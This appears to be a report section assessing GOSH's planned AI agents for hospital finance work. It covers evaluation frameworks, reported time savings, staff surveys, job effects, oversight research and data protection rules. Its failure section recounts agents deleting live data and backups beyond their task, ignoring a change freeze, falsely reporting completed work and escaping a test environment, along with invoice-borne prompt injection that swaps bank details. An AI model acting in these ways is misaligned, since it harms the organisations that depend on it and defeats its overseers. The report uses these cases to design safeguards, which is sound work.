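The scribe trial also produced a framework for judging other products, called NHS T.E.S.T. (Technology Evaluation Safety Test). NHS England's London region asked for it, and five of the seven people who wrote the paper introducing it work at GOSH. Sridharan and colleagues describe two parts. Section A is pass or fail, and covers cybersecurity, data governance, clinical safety, bias, technical requirements, business continuity and adaptability to changing technology. Section B scores the product's benefits in 12 areas, such as clinical effectiveness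 and the effect on the workforce. The score determines whether the product is rated gold or silver.

Sridharan and colleagues write that NHS hospitals run pilots out of fear of missing out, and they warn of "positivity advocacy bias", in which enthusiastic staff push a technology without seeing its risks. Their own trial was also at risk of this bias, because the clinicians volunteered and the hospital that led the evaluation later adopted the product.

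The framework doesn't fully protect against misleading results, because a large enough NHS pilot can earn gold without a randomised trial. Making a before-and-after pilot bigger reduces the effect of chance, but doesn't correct for a busy winter or volunteers who were keen from the start. A trial like the one at St George's could become large enough for gold without including a comparison group. The framework would be stronger if gold required a comparison group.

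Sridharan and colleagues say that hospitals can adapt T.E.S.T. to other kinds of software. For an accounts agent, the scoring would need different weights, because the agent has little to offer under clinical effectiveness. More importantly, none of the seven headings in Section A directly covers what a product may do without a person's approval. A version for agents could include a pass-or-fail list of every action the agent can take, who approves each one and how staff can reverse it.

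### From scribes to agents

GOSH can reuse much of the scribe trial's method. DRIVE increased exposure to real patients in stages, and kept each London site on a single version of the software for as long as the site took part. The trial also showed how much early results can depend on set-up. At one of the first sites, 86 percent of clinicians who answered the question would not have recommended the scribe, which DRIVE attributes partly to poor training, templates and microphones. If the first finance officers to use an agent dislike it, GOSH should find out why before concluding that agents don't work.

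Agents will be easier to test in one respect. DRIVE gave up on scoring clinic notes because reviewers couldn't agree on what a good one was, but there is a correct answer to whether the hospital owes a supplier £860 or £680, even if finding it takes some work.

A scribe's draft is easier for a person to check than an agent's report. GOSH's *Ambient Voice Technology 'AI-Scribe' FAQs* explains that the clinician checks and edits each draft before saving it to the patient's record. That check is fairly quick, because the clinician was just in the room and remembers what the patient said. A finance officer who reads an agent's report wasn't there when the agent searched the mailbox and the purchase orders. To be sure that an invoice is missing, the officer has to repeat at least part of the search, and a thorough check could take almost as long as doing the job by hand.

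The time savings from scribes are weak evidence about the savings from agents, because a scribe can save time even when a clinician reads every word of the draft, whereas an agent saves the most when staff leave its work unchecked. GOSH should therefore report the agents' time savings together with the share of their work that staff checked. It should also count the minutes spent on checking. The London trial's figure for shorter appointments did not include checking done after the patient had gone.

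## What hospitals, suppliers and staff report

Several hospitals and NHS bodies already use agents or simpler automation for office work. That work is much more like supplier reconciliation than writing clinic notes is, but the accounts of it are weaker evidence than the scribe trials, because most come from the company that sold the software or from a manager who chose it.

### Hours saved in other offices

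Boston Children's Hospital, another large children's hospital, also uses AI on its invoices. According to OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), AI there receives and routes supply chain invoices and replies to them. The hospital also uses AI to plan operating theatre time. Its more than 50 automations have saved about 60,000 hours, which OpenAI equates to more than $7 million of "redeployed labor".

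Sixty thousand hours is about a year's work for 33 full-time staff. The two figures imply a value of about $117 an hour, or $210,000 for a full-time year, which is high for invoice processing. Either much of the saved time belonged to senior staff, or the hospital valued it generously. OpenAI, which supplies the software, doesn't say what period the figures cover or how the hours were counted.

NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), which provides finance and other office services to NHS organisations, shows its calculations in *Strengthening financial reconciliation with process automation at NCL ICB*. The document describes a project at North Central London Integrated Care Board, a regional body that plans and pays for NHS care. Since July 2025, software has compared the board's ledger with its financial reports overnight and flagged discrepancies for staff. A second automation, which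 reads invoices, followed in March 2026.

The "5,000 hours of finance capacity freed" in the case study matches 150,000 invoices at two minutes each, which is about how long staff used to spend on an invoice. But 150,000 is the number of invoices that the board's successor, formed by a merger in April 2026, expects to receive in a year. According to the case study, the original board handled just over 25,000 invoices, which would have taken about 830 hours.

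It also reports a 95 percent cut in manual effort, though some of that probably had little to do with software. Eight teams had each been doing the same daily reconciliation. If one team had done it for all eight, 87.5 percent of that work would have disappeared without any automation. GOSH should check its own finance office for this kind of duplication before crediting the agents with removing it.

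NHS SBS uses AI agents in its own help centre, where an assistant called Agent Murphy answers routine invoice queries and passes harder ones to specialists. Digital Health's *NHS SBS and Salesforce launch AI finance support platform* (2026) gives NHS SBS's figures, including a 20 percent fall in average handling time. An assistant that answered one query in five almost instantly would produce this saving even if staff took as long as before over the rest, so the figure doesn't show that staff are resolving difficult queries faster.

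At Rotherham's hospital trust, an agent has taken first-line IT support requests since 28 January 2026, and calls to the help desk have fallen by 28 percent, according to Digital Health's *Rotherham NHS FT cuts IT help desk calls by 28% with AI* (2026). Fewer calls are good for help desk staff, but the number of problems solved would be a better measure of how well the agent works, because calls also fall when people give up and ask a colleague.

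Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust already has agents that help with financial forecasting, staff questions about HR, and recruitment. Its chief executive, Mark Cubbon, says early HR pilots suggest that agents could cut the time spent on some administrative tasks "by up to half". Microsoft's *One of England's largest NHS Trusts is scaling up AI capabilities* and Digital Health's *Manchester trust to expand use of Microsoft's AI tools* (2026) both quote this statement, so they count as one source. "Up to half" describes the best case, and neither account gives an average.

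Two other projects involve invoices but have no published results. Barts Health, which runs five hospitals in London, handles about 400,000 pages of supplier invoices a year. The IT company Version 1 is building a system to read them, which it describes in *Why one of the UK's largest healthcare providers chose AI*, written before the system went live. The software will give each piece of extracted data a confidence score, and staff will concentrate on invoices with low scores. Barts already has rule-based software that does the job adequately, so it could compare AI with fixed rules. GOSH has not announced such a comparison.

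The other customer, HCA Healthcare UK, is a private hospital group that chose Hyland's accounts payable software. Hyland (2025) announced the sale in January of that year, listing products that capture invoice data, manage approvals and let suppliers check on their invoices. HCA may therefore have well over a year's experience of using GOSH's supplier for closely related work, and its finance team would be worth contacting.

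None of these accounts of invoice work gives an error rate, and a figure for hours saved is hard to use without one. Suppose software saves 5,000 hours of finance work, worth £125,000 at £25 an hour, but lets through 100 duplicate payments of £430 each that staff would have caught. If the hospital never recovers that £43,000, it loses about a third of the saving.

### Whether the programme is the first of its kind

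Hyland and GOSH both call Agentic Hospital a first-of-its-kind agentic AI programme "in an NHS hospital". Manchester and Rotherham had AI agents for office work months earlier, so the claim is wrong if it means the first use of such agents in an NHS hospital.

| Organisation | Work | Status before GOSH's announcement | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotherham | IT support | In use since January 2026 | An earlier agent in an NHS trust |
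| Manchester | Finance forecasts, HR, recruitment | In use by March 2026 | Earlier agents, including in finance |
| NHS SBS | Invoice queries | In use by May 2026 | Earlier finance agents, but not in a hospital |
| North Central London | Reconciliation, reading invoices | In use since July 2025 | A similar task, but not in a hospital and apparently not an agent |
| Barts Health | Reading invoices | Being built when Version 1 described it | Mostly a fixed process |
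| HCA Healthcare UK | Accounts payable | Chosen by January 2025 | A private hospital group |

Suppliers use the word "agent" loosely, which makes any claim to be first hard to check. *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note-taking tool across NHS* (Horton, 2026) describes Clinical AI Agent, which Barts and two other trusts have piloted. Despite its name, it is mainly an AI scribe. Some of Manchester's agents may do little more than answer questions. But a definition strict enough to exclude them might also exclude a GOSH agent that only compares two lists and flags the differences.

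Guy's and St Thomas', another London trust, plans to use AI throughout a patient's treatment in its PATH initiative, starting with the waiting list, where more than 53,000 people need a first appointment. Software agents from the US company Hippocratic AI would contact patients about matters other than diagnosis. In Healthcare Management's *Guy's and St Thomas' collaborates with leading AI companies*, the trust's clinical lead for innovation calls this "a first for the NHS", which rivals Great Ormond Street's claim. The article's figures, such as 2.49 million patient calls, are the supplier's totals to date and don't show what happened at the trust.

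Agents are also becoming easy for any trust to build. NHS England expected more than 500,000 staff to have Microsoft's Copilot by October 2026, and listed finance and procurement among the tool's uses. Microsoft says the agreement includes Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own agents. Many hospitals could therefore have small, unannounced agents in their finance offices.

The programme starts with two administrative tasks, and extending it to the whole hospital is a plan for later. Hyland's chief executive nevertheless presents that scope as another distinction, telling Robinson that the work covers "an entire institution, not just one department at a time". University Hospitals of Leicester is already rebuilding its whole HR operation around agents, jointly with the hospitals in Northamptonshire, and aims to make 50 to 70 percent of administrative work fully or partly autonomous,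 according to HSJ.

The claim is more plausible if it refers to the test. None of the accounts above describes an NHS hospital measuring its agents against the manual process, as GOSH plans to do. In that case, the evidence would be new, but GOSH will have to publish it, including any poor results, for the claim to be of much use to anyone else.

### The surveys behind the case for agents

The burnout figure that ICT&health cited comes from the NHS Staff Survey (2026), in which 31.47 percent of staff said they "often" or "always" felt burnt out because of their work. The organisers invited more than 1.5 million people in autumn 2025, and 766,285 of them (49 percent) replied.

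Burnout had risen from 30.26 percent the year before but was still below the 34.66 percent recorded in 2021. The survey question doesn't cover causes, but *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), an analysis by NHS Providers, which represents trusts, points to demand growing faster than the NHS can provide care and says job cuts at many trusts probably contributed. Only about a third of staff said their organisation had enough people for them to do their jobs properly. Software that saves time could help with the staff shortage, but the survey doesn't show how much of the burnout comes from paperwork.

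About 14 percent of the people who replied to the survey, 105,201 in all, worked in administrative and clerical jobs. NHS Employers' *Beating burnout in the NHS* (2026) reports that burnout rose in every occupational group, particularly among clinical staff, and was highest among ambulance workers, at 39.84 percent. An agent that spares a finance officer some tedious work could reduce burnout directly, even if clinicians don't benefit. The partners could reasonably argue this, and it is easier to defend than a promise of more time with patients.

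The second survey, which the research company Censuswide carried out for Heidi, does concern clinical work. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says* that it covered 1,000 NHS healthcare professionals and excluded trainees. Four in five said their administrative burden had increased. They reported an average of 1.3 hours of administrative work "on top of a full day of patient care", so the figure seems to describe extra time at the end of the day. A doctor's total paperwork, including letters written between appointments, is probably greater.

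The 80 percent figure would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if Censuswide had chosen its 1,000 respondents at random. But Lagonsin doesn't say how the respondents were found, and people who use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Heidi also sells an AI scribe, and the survey found that documentation was the biggest source of pressure, named by 56 percent. That finding is believable, but Heidi's product probably influenced which questions the survey asked.

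A third survey, which YouGov carried out for NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), gives a different picture of what staff want. Of the staff surveyed, 28 percent said they spent more than ten hours a week on administration. Asked what would help, 67 percent chose more joined-up systems, 56 percent standard processes across the NHS, and only 26 percent more automation of routine tasks. NHS SBS sells shared services, so the first two answers suit it. But it also sells automation, so it had no obvious reason to play down demand for more. NHS SBS's *Robotic Process Automation* advertises more than 80 software robots and 450,000 hours saved.

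An agent can partly make up for systems that don't connect by copying information between them. Staff who ask for joined-up systems might accept that as a temporary fix, but the hospital would then have less reason to connect the systems properly, and would also have to maintain the agent.

### From a finance office to a clinic

GPs in Heidi's survey most often complained about referrals and letters, and surgeons about chasing test results. A reconciliation agent does neither job. For its savings to help clinicians through the hospital's budget, several things have to happen:

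1. The agent has to save finance staff more time than they spend checking its work.
2. The hospital has to turn the saved hours into money, by leaving a post empty or avoiding a new one, or else move a finance officer to other work.
3. Managers have to spend the money on clinical or administrative support for clinics, when they could use it to reduce a deficit.
4. The new support has to take over work that clinicians do now.

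The process can easily stop at the second step. If an agent saves each of ten finance officers half an hour a day, the total is 25 hours a week, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. But the hospital still pays ten salaries. The officers may use the time to clear a backlog or go home on time, which is good for them but frees no money for clinics.

Even if every step works, each clinician would gain little time. NHS SBS projects savings of 5,000 hours a year for a regional body with 150,000 invoices. If a hospital could turn all of those hours into help for 1,000 clinicians who each work 220 days a year, each would gain about 1.4 minutes a day, compared with the 78 minutes of extra administration in Heidi's survey. The hospital would do better to concentrate the hours, equivalent to about three extra administrators, on a few overloaded clinics, where they might make a visible difference.

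Late payment can affect nurses more directly if a supplier holds back deliveries, because they then have to find a substitute or borrow from another ward. In the staff survey, only 56 percent said they had adequate materials, supplies and equipment, but the survey doesn't show whether unpaid invoices contributed. GOSH could count how often suppliers put its account on hold before and after it starts using the agents.

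The agents could also create work for clinicians. If they find more discrepancies than the finance team did, wards will get more questions about whether deliveries arrived. That may be worth it for a £2,150 invoice, but probably isn't for a £12 one.

The most plausible benefit to clinicians is that GOSH learns how to build and supervise agents in finance and later applies the method to referrals or appointment letters. But it would come from those later agents, and GOSH would have to test them separately. Even when software saves clinicians' own time, hospitals have to plan how to use it. On 2 December 2026, the Health Innovation Network published recommendations on turning time saved by AI scribes into benefits for patients, staff and services, in *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?*

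### Acceptance by staff and families

In Heidi's survey of clinicians, only 10 percent had never used AI in a clinical setting, and 65 percent had mostly taught themselves to use it, without guidance at work. Their main worries were patient privacy (35 percent), relying on AI too much (30 percent) and accuracy (28 percent). They most often asked policymakers for clear accountability when AI contributes to a clinical decision (35 percent).

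Those answers are about tools that the clinicians mostly chose for themselves, whereas a finance officer would be using an agent introduced by their employer. In the staff survey, 48.63 percent of NHS staff said they were involved in deciding on changes that affected their area of work. The share who were confident that their organisation would act if they spoke up about a concern was 47.59 percent, the lowest figure in five years. That confidence matters when a hospital relies on staff to report an agent's mistakes.

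Staff who use AI tools, including those in finance offices, also need time to look for mistakes. Healthcare Management's *AI to cut paperwork to free up doctors' time for patients* covers the government's announcement of an AI tool for drafting hospital discharge documents. Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents NHS organisations, welcomed the tool but said staff would need enough time to verify its accuracy.

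Seventy percent of the clinicians in Heidi's survey said that patients felt positive about AI in their care. The survey didn't include patients, and those who dislike AI may not mention it to the doctor who is using it. Hippocratic AI reports that patients gave its calls an average satisfaction rating of 8.95 out of 10, but the published figure doesn't show how many hung up or declined to give a rating.

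None of the three surveys asked parents or young people about AI, although their views matter most at a children's hospital. Results from clinicians who mostly treat adults are a poor substitute. Parents usually make the decisions for a young child, but a 15-year-old with a long-term illness may have strong views about which people or AI systems read their records, and may disagree with their parents.

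GOSH doesn't need families' approval to have an agent match invoices, but it would be wise to ask them before an agent handles appointments or messages, and to ask about specific tasks. A parent who says yes to "Are you comfortable with AI in your child's care?" may be thinking only of reminder texts, when the question could also cover diagnosis.

### What happens to the jobs

Public accounts of these projects usually avoid the subject of job losses. Version 1 says the finance teams at Barts "are not going anywhere". OpenAI says Boston Children's redeployed the labour it saved, but doesn't say where the people went. In Rotherham, the head of IT service management said demand for support had been rising and the trust couldn't increase headcount, so the agent seems to have taken on work that would otherwise have fallen to existing staff.

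NHS SBS says the 5,000 hours it expects the North Central London project to save equal about three full-time posts. It also says the software will let the merged organisation handle far more invoices without extra staff. Managers will decide whether to make three people redundant, leave three vacancies unfilled or give three people time for better work.

Leicester's figures suggest that its programme may also reduce the number of posts. HSJ reports that the trust's programme has identified more than £18 million of cost reductions over three years and is expected to free more than 60,000 hours for frontline care. If both figures cover the same period, the saving is about £300 for each hour freed. Even if the trust frees 60,000 hours every year, the saving is about £100 an hour, far more than an HR officer costs. Most of the £18 million must therefore come from something other than staff time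 freed. Some could come from cheaper contracts or less temporary staffing, but an HR department would find it difficult to save that much without having fewer posts.

NHS SBS expects AI agents eventually to handle up to half of the demand for its services. If demand stayed the same, it would need fewer staff for that work, but the cut would be less than half because the agents would take the easier queries and the rest would take longer on average. The remaining staff would have a harder job, with fewer simple queries between the difficult ones.

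Job cuts could also undermine the argument that agents will reduce burnout. If NHS Providers is right that recent cuts added to the pressure on staff, a hospital that removes posts as soon as it introduces an agent may increase burnout among those who remain. It would also lose people who can do the work by hand, and it will need them if the agent fails or the supplier raises its prices.

In his statement about the programme, Sridharan talks of "freeing up capacity for our staff" but doesn't say what the finance team would do with it. This uncertainty could affect the quality of the test, because GOSH needs finance officers to explain their methods, define a correct answer and help investigate disagreements with the agent. Officers who suspect they are training their replacement have little reason to share what they know about individual suppliers. For example, they might not mention that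 one always lists the Christmas delivery twice.

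## Recorded failures of AI agents and of the people checking them

The finance officers who know the hospital's suppliers will probably also check the agents' work. Case reports and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the mistakes they would have to catch.

### Four kinds of failure

An agent can carry out a wrong action as smoothly as a right one. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from November 2026, reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox. An accounts agent asked to remove duplicate invoices could similarly delete one of two genuine invoices for £430. That mistake could be harder to spot than a missing syllabus, because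 the finance team might not notice it until the supplier asked for payment.

A false entry can be harder to spot than a deletion. Nolan (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI summary in his medical record wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. NHS officials called this a one-off human error, but the software had produced the false diagnosis before a person let it through.

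Agents sometimes act well beyond their task. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of software from PocketOS, a company that serves car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent hit a login problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete stored data, apparently to fix the problem. The data belonged to the live system, and its backups were deleted too. The cloud provider's set-up did not require confirmation for the deletion.

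The company's founder, Jer Crane, said he had given the agent explicit safety rules. Fortune (2025) described a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the damage, but they also had enough access to cause it. At a hospital, an agent that searches the finance mailbox might find a password that somebody had emailed to a colleague. If it also had a general tool for connecting to other systems, it could use the password to do more than the hospital had approved.

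Prompt injection is a particular risk for a reconciliation agent because outsiders write most of the documents it reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a hypothetical supplier's invoice in which a hidden instruction makes an AI assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with a criminal's. In tests reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026), instructions placed in an invoice misled several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that can only write reports can't redirect a payment by itself, but a finance officer might copy false bank details from its report into the ledger.

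Agents also report work they haven't done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. In accounts, the equivalent would be an agent reporting that it had checked three delivery records for the £2,150 invoice when it had opened only two. A finance officer would find this hard to notice, because the report is the obvious place to check the agent's work.

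In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were in a cybersecurity evaluation, where agents typically look for weaknesses and can run commands on a computer. By contrast, a hospital finance agent reconciling a statement needs only a few fixed tools, such as an invoice search, and access to one department's records. The two cases would be more alike if the hospital gave its agent a general tool for running code or a large set of passwords. PocketOS is the more useful warning for GOSH because the agent there was doing routine work and had too much access.

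### Why case reports don't give a failure rate

None of these cases shows how often agents fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the bigger problem is that the count comes without the total number of jobs the agents did. The failure rate would be nearly 2 percent if the 188 cases came from 10,000 jobs, but about one in 530,000 if they came from 100 million.

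The cases that become public are also unusual. A deleted database makes the news, but a duplicate payment of £430 probably doesn't, even if somebody discovers it. Most of the accounts above first came from people whose files or data had disappeared, who had good reason to be angry and only a partial view of the cause.

Accounts of the same event can differ too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but Live Science updated its article to say that the cloud provider had restored the data. The agent's apology included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence.

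GOSH will know how many statements its agents have processed, so it can calculate a failure rate. That rate should include near misses, such as a wrong payment request that the software blocked, because a few months of careful testing may produce no losses.

### Why people miss an agent's mistakes

The usual protection against all these failures is to have a person check the agent's work. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people catch far fewer mistakes than those who rely on such checks assume.

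*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

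Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent on average, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent.

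Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the drop on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice the drop in the averages. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether these doctors would have done better without it.

Checking an agent's finished work is closer to what a finance officer would do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of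 5. A finance officer could be similarly overconfident in a reconciliation because the totals match.

Participants became more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task in which the agent had obviously failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the same pattern holds in accounts, a finance team that catches a bad error could be skimming reports again the next day.

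People don't always defer to machines. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes and similar tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those notes had so many errors that a reviewer would expect to find one, whereas a good agent gives reviewers much less reason to be suspicious. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, so the doctors were apparently not copying its assessments. But that trial did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

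Mistakes also become easier to miss as they become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In the original experiment, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, searchers can still tell them from harmless objects about as well, but they require more evidence before calling something a target and may stop searching sooner, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Boredom probably contributes, since *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links the misses to wandering attention.

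Reading invoices and scanning luggage are different tasks, but both involve looking through many normal items for a rare bad one. Suppose an agent improves from ten wrong reports in every 100 to one, and its reviewer's miss rate rises from 10 to 30 percent as a result. The number of wrong reports that get past the reviewer falls from 1 to 0.3 in every 100. The better agent is still safer overall, but a 90 percent drop in its mistakes produces only a 70 percent drop in those that get through.

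A missing item is especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. Checking for omissions also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

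### What helps the reviewer

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports show their screeners false ones. Software projects stored images of weapons onto X-rays of the bags and gives the screener feedback on the response, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. The method also measures how well each screener performs.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested probe trials on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers either mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets or inserted a block of 50 in which half had one, and told students afterwards whether a target had been there. With either method, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Later experiments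 showed that the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones.

If GOSH planted only swapped digits, officers would learn to look for swapped digits. The planted errors would also have to include missing invoices, duplicates and false bank details, and the software would have to remove them before they affected a payment. The hospital would probably plant far fewer than one error for every five real items, because each takes up staff time. Nobody has shown how low the proportion can go in an accounts office before the benefit disappears.

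Random sampling is more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them, because staff never see most of the mistakes. They can catch more by concentrating on doubtful cases, if the agent identifies these well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6 percent of one system's work and 39.2 percent of the other's. If GOSH compared agents on accuracy alone, it could easily choose one that needs more human review.

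A second check works best when the checker hasn't seen the first answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. For a large invoice, the officer could look up the order and delivery record before opening the agent's report. Having two people check everything would be expensive, and Becker and colleagues note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces misses of rare targets.

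Other AI models can provide a cheaper second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors again diagnosed six cases, three of them with errors in the AI recommendation. One group also saw a figure for the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a doctor less careful, and the published summary doesn't give separate results for such cases.

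Staff should have to approve only the actions that carry real risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. If an officer has to approve 200 requests a day and 199 are for harmless searches, the officer is likely to approve the one to change a supplier's bank details without reading it carefully. If the agent could search without approval, the officer would have only that one request to check.

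Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it, and they recommend rotating reviewers and maintaining their expertise. This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, but the precaution takes little effort. Each finance officer could continue to reconcile a few suppliers' accounts by hand after the agents take over the rest.

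### Which safeguards answer which failures

Some safeguards prevent a failure, while others only help people to find or repair it.

| Failure | Limited access rights | Approval before payment | Audit trail | Stop and undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong change to a record | Prevent it if the agent can only read | Can stop a resulting payment | Helps staff trace the old figure | Restores the record |
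| Acting beyond the task | Prevent most of it | Covers payments only | Helps staff find what the agent used | Limits the damage |
| Prompt injection | Keep the agent from changing bank details | Works if staff confirm the details elsewhere | Helps staff find the document | Little use once the money has gone |
| False report of finished work | Little effect | Weak if the approver relies on the report | Exposes it if staff compare the two | Little use until someone notices |

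Limited access rights are the strongest protection because they work even when a reviewer is tired or a model doesn't follow its instructions. The PocketOS deletion could not have happened if the agent had been unable to reach the key or the live storage. But the hospital has to limit everything an agent can reach, including old passwords in shared folders, not just the tools on its official list. Even with read-only access, an agent can still make errors in its report.

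Approval before payment adds protection only if the approver checks something other than the agent's report. For new bank details, that means calling the supplier on a number the hospital already had, because anyone who forged the details could also have changed the phone number on the invoice.

An audit trail can help people find an error, but it does not by itself prevent one and may be of little help even to the person reading it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, although the agent's steps were on the screen. In a later study, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy and left them more confident when they missed one. GOSH should therefore treat the records from Hyland's AI Control Tower as a tool for investigation, not as a check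 on each payment.

The audit trail also has to come from the software that runs the tools. A simple program could then compare the trail with the agent's own report. If the report mentions three delivery records but the trail shows that the agent opened only two, the program could send the case back before an officer reads it. This would catch some false reports without needing anyone's attention, but it would miss a case where the agent opened all three records and misread one.

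A stop button helps when an agent makes a series of mistakes slowly, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. For fast actions, the hospital needs automatic limits, such as a maximum number of records that an agent can change in one job. It also needs backups that the agent can't reach, and should practise restoring them. The law professor and PocketOS both got their data back because a copy survived elsewhere. A backup can't recover a payment, so the hospital should keep requiring a person's approval for payments long after it has stopped requiring it for searches and draft emails.

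## The rules an NHS hospital must meet, and the step into clinical work

Some safeguards against agents' mistakes are legal duties rather than optional good practice. Few of these duties apply to an agent that matches invoices, which is another reason to start in the finance office. Many more apply once an agent deals with patients, and complying with one of them could take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

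### Data protection

UK GDPR, the main data protection law, covers any use of information about an identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the information is the controller, and a company that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. GOSH is presumably the controller of the data its agents use, with Hyland and AWS as processors. If Hyland also used the hospital's documents to improve its own products, it would probably become a controller for that use and need its own legal grounds for it.

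A controller must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts work that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must cover what could go wrong for them and how the controller will reduce the risk. The controller must also keep it up to date, as Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* notes in discussing recruitment software. An agent that reads children's medical records would almost certainly need an assessment. A finance agent might not, but GOSH would be sensible to write one anyway, because an invoice for a made-to-measure wheelchair can name the child who will use it.

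In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, warns about agents with vaguely defined purposes, agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that infer health information nobody meant them to have. The ICO's *Next steps* says the report is early thinking and should not be treated as guidance.

A call for evidence followed on 8 October. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a 37-page account of how the regulator currently applies the law to agents. The document isn't binding, but the replies will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The call makes 30 requests for evidence, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). Several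 of these concern problems GOSH will have to solve, such as how to keep tamper-evident logs that identify each agent, and how to divide responsibilities between the companies involved.

ICO official Richard Nevinson has already made the regulator's position on responsibility clear, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a November report on advertising, concludes that agents don't create a new set of data protection requirements in that field. It also tells organisations to get evidence from their suppliers and not to rely on contracts alone. For GOSH, that would mean seeing Hyland's access controls work on test documents.

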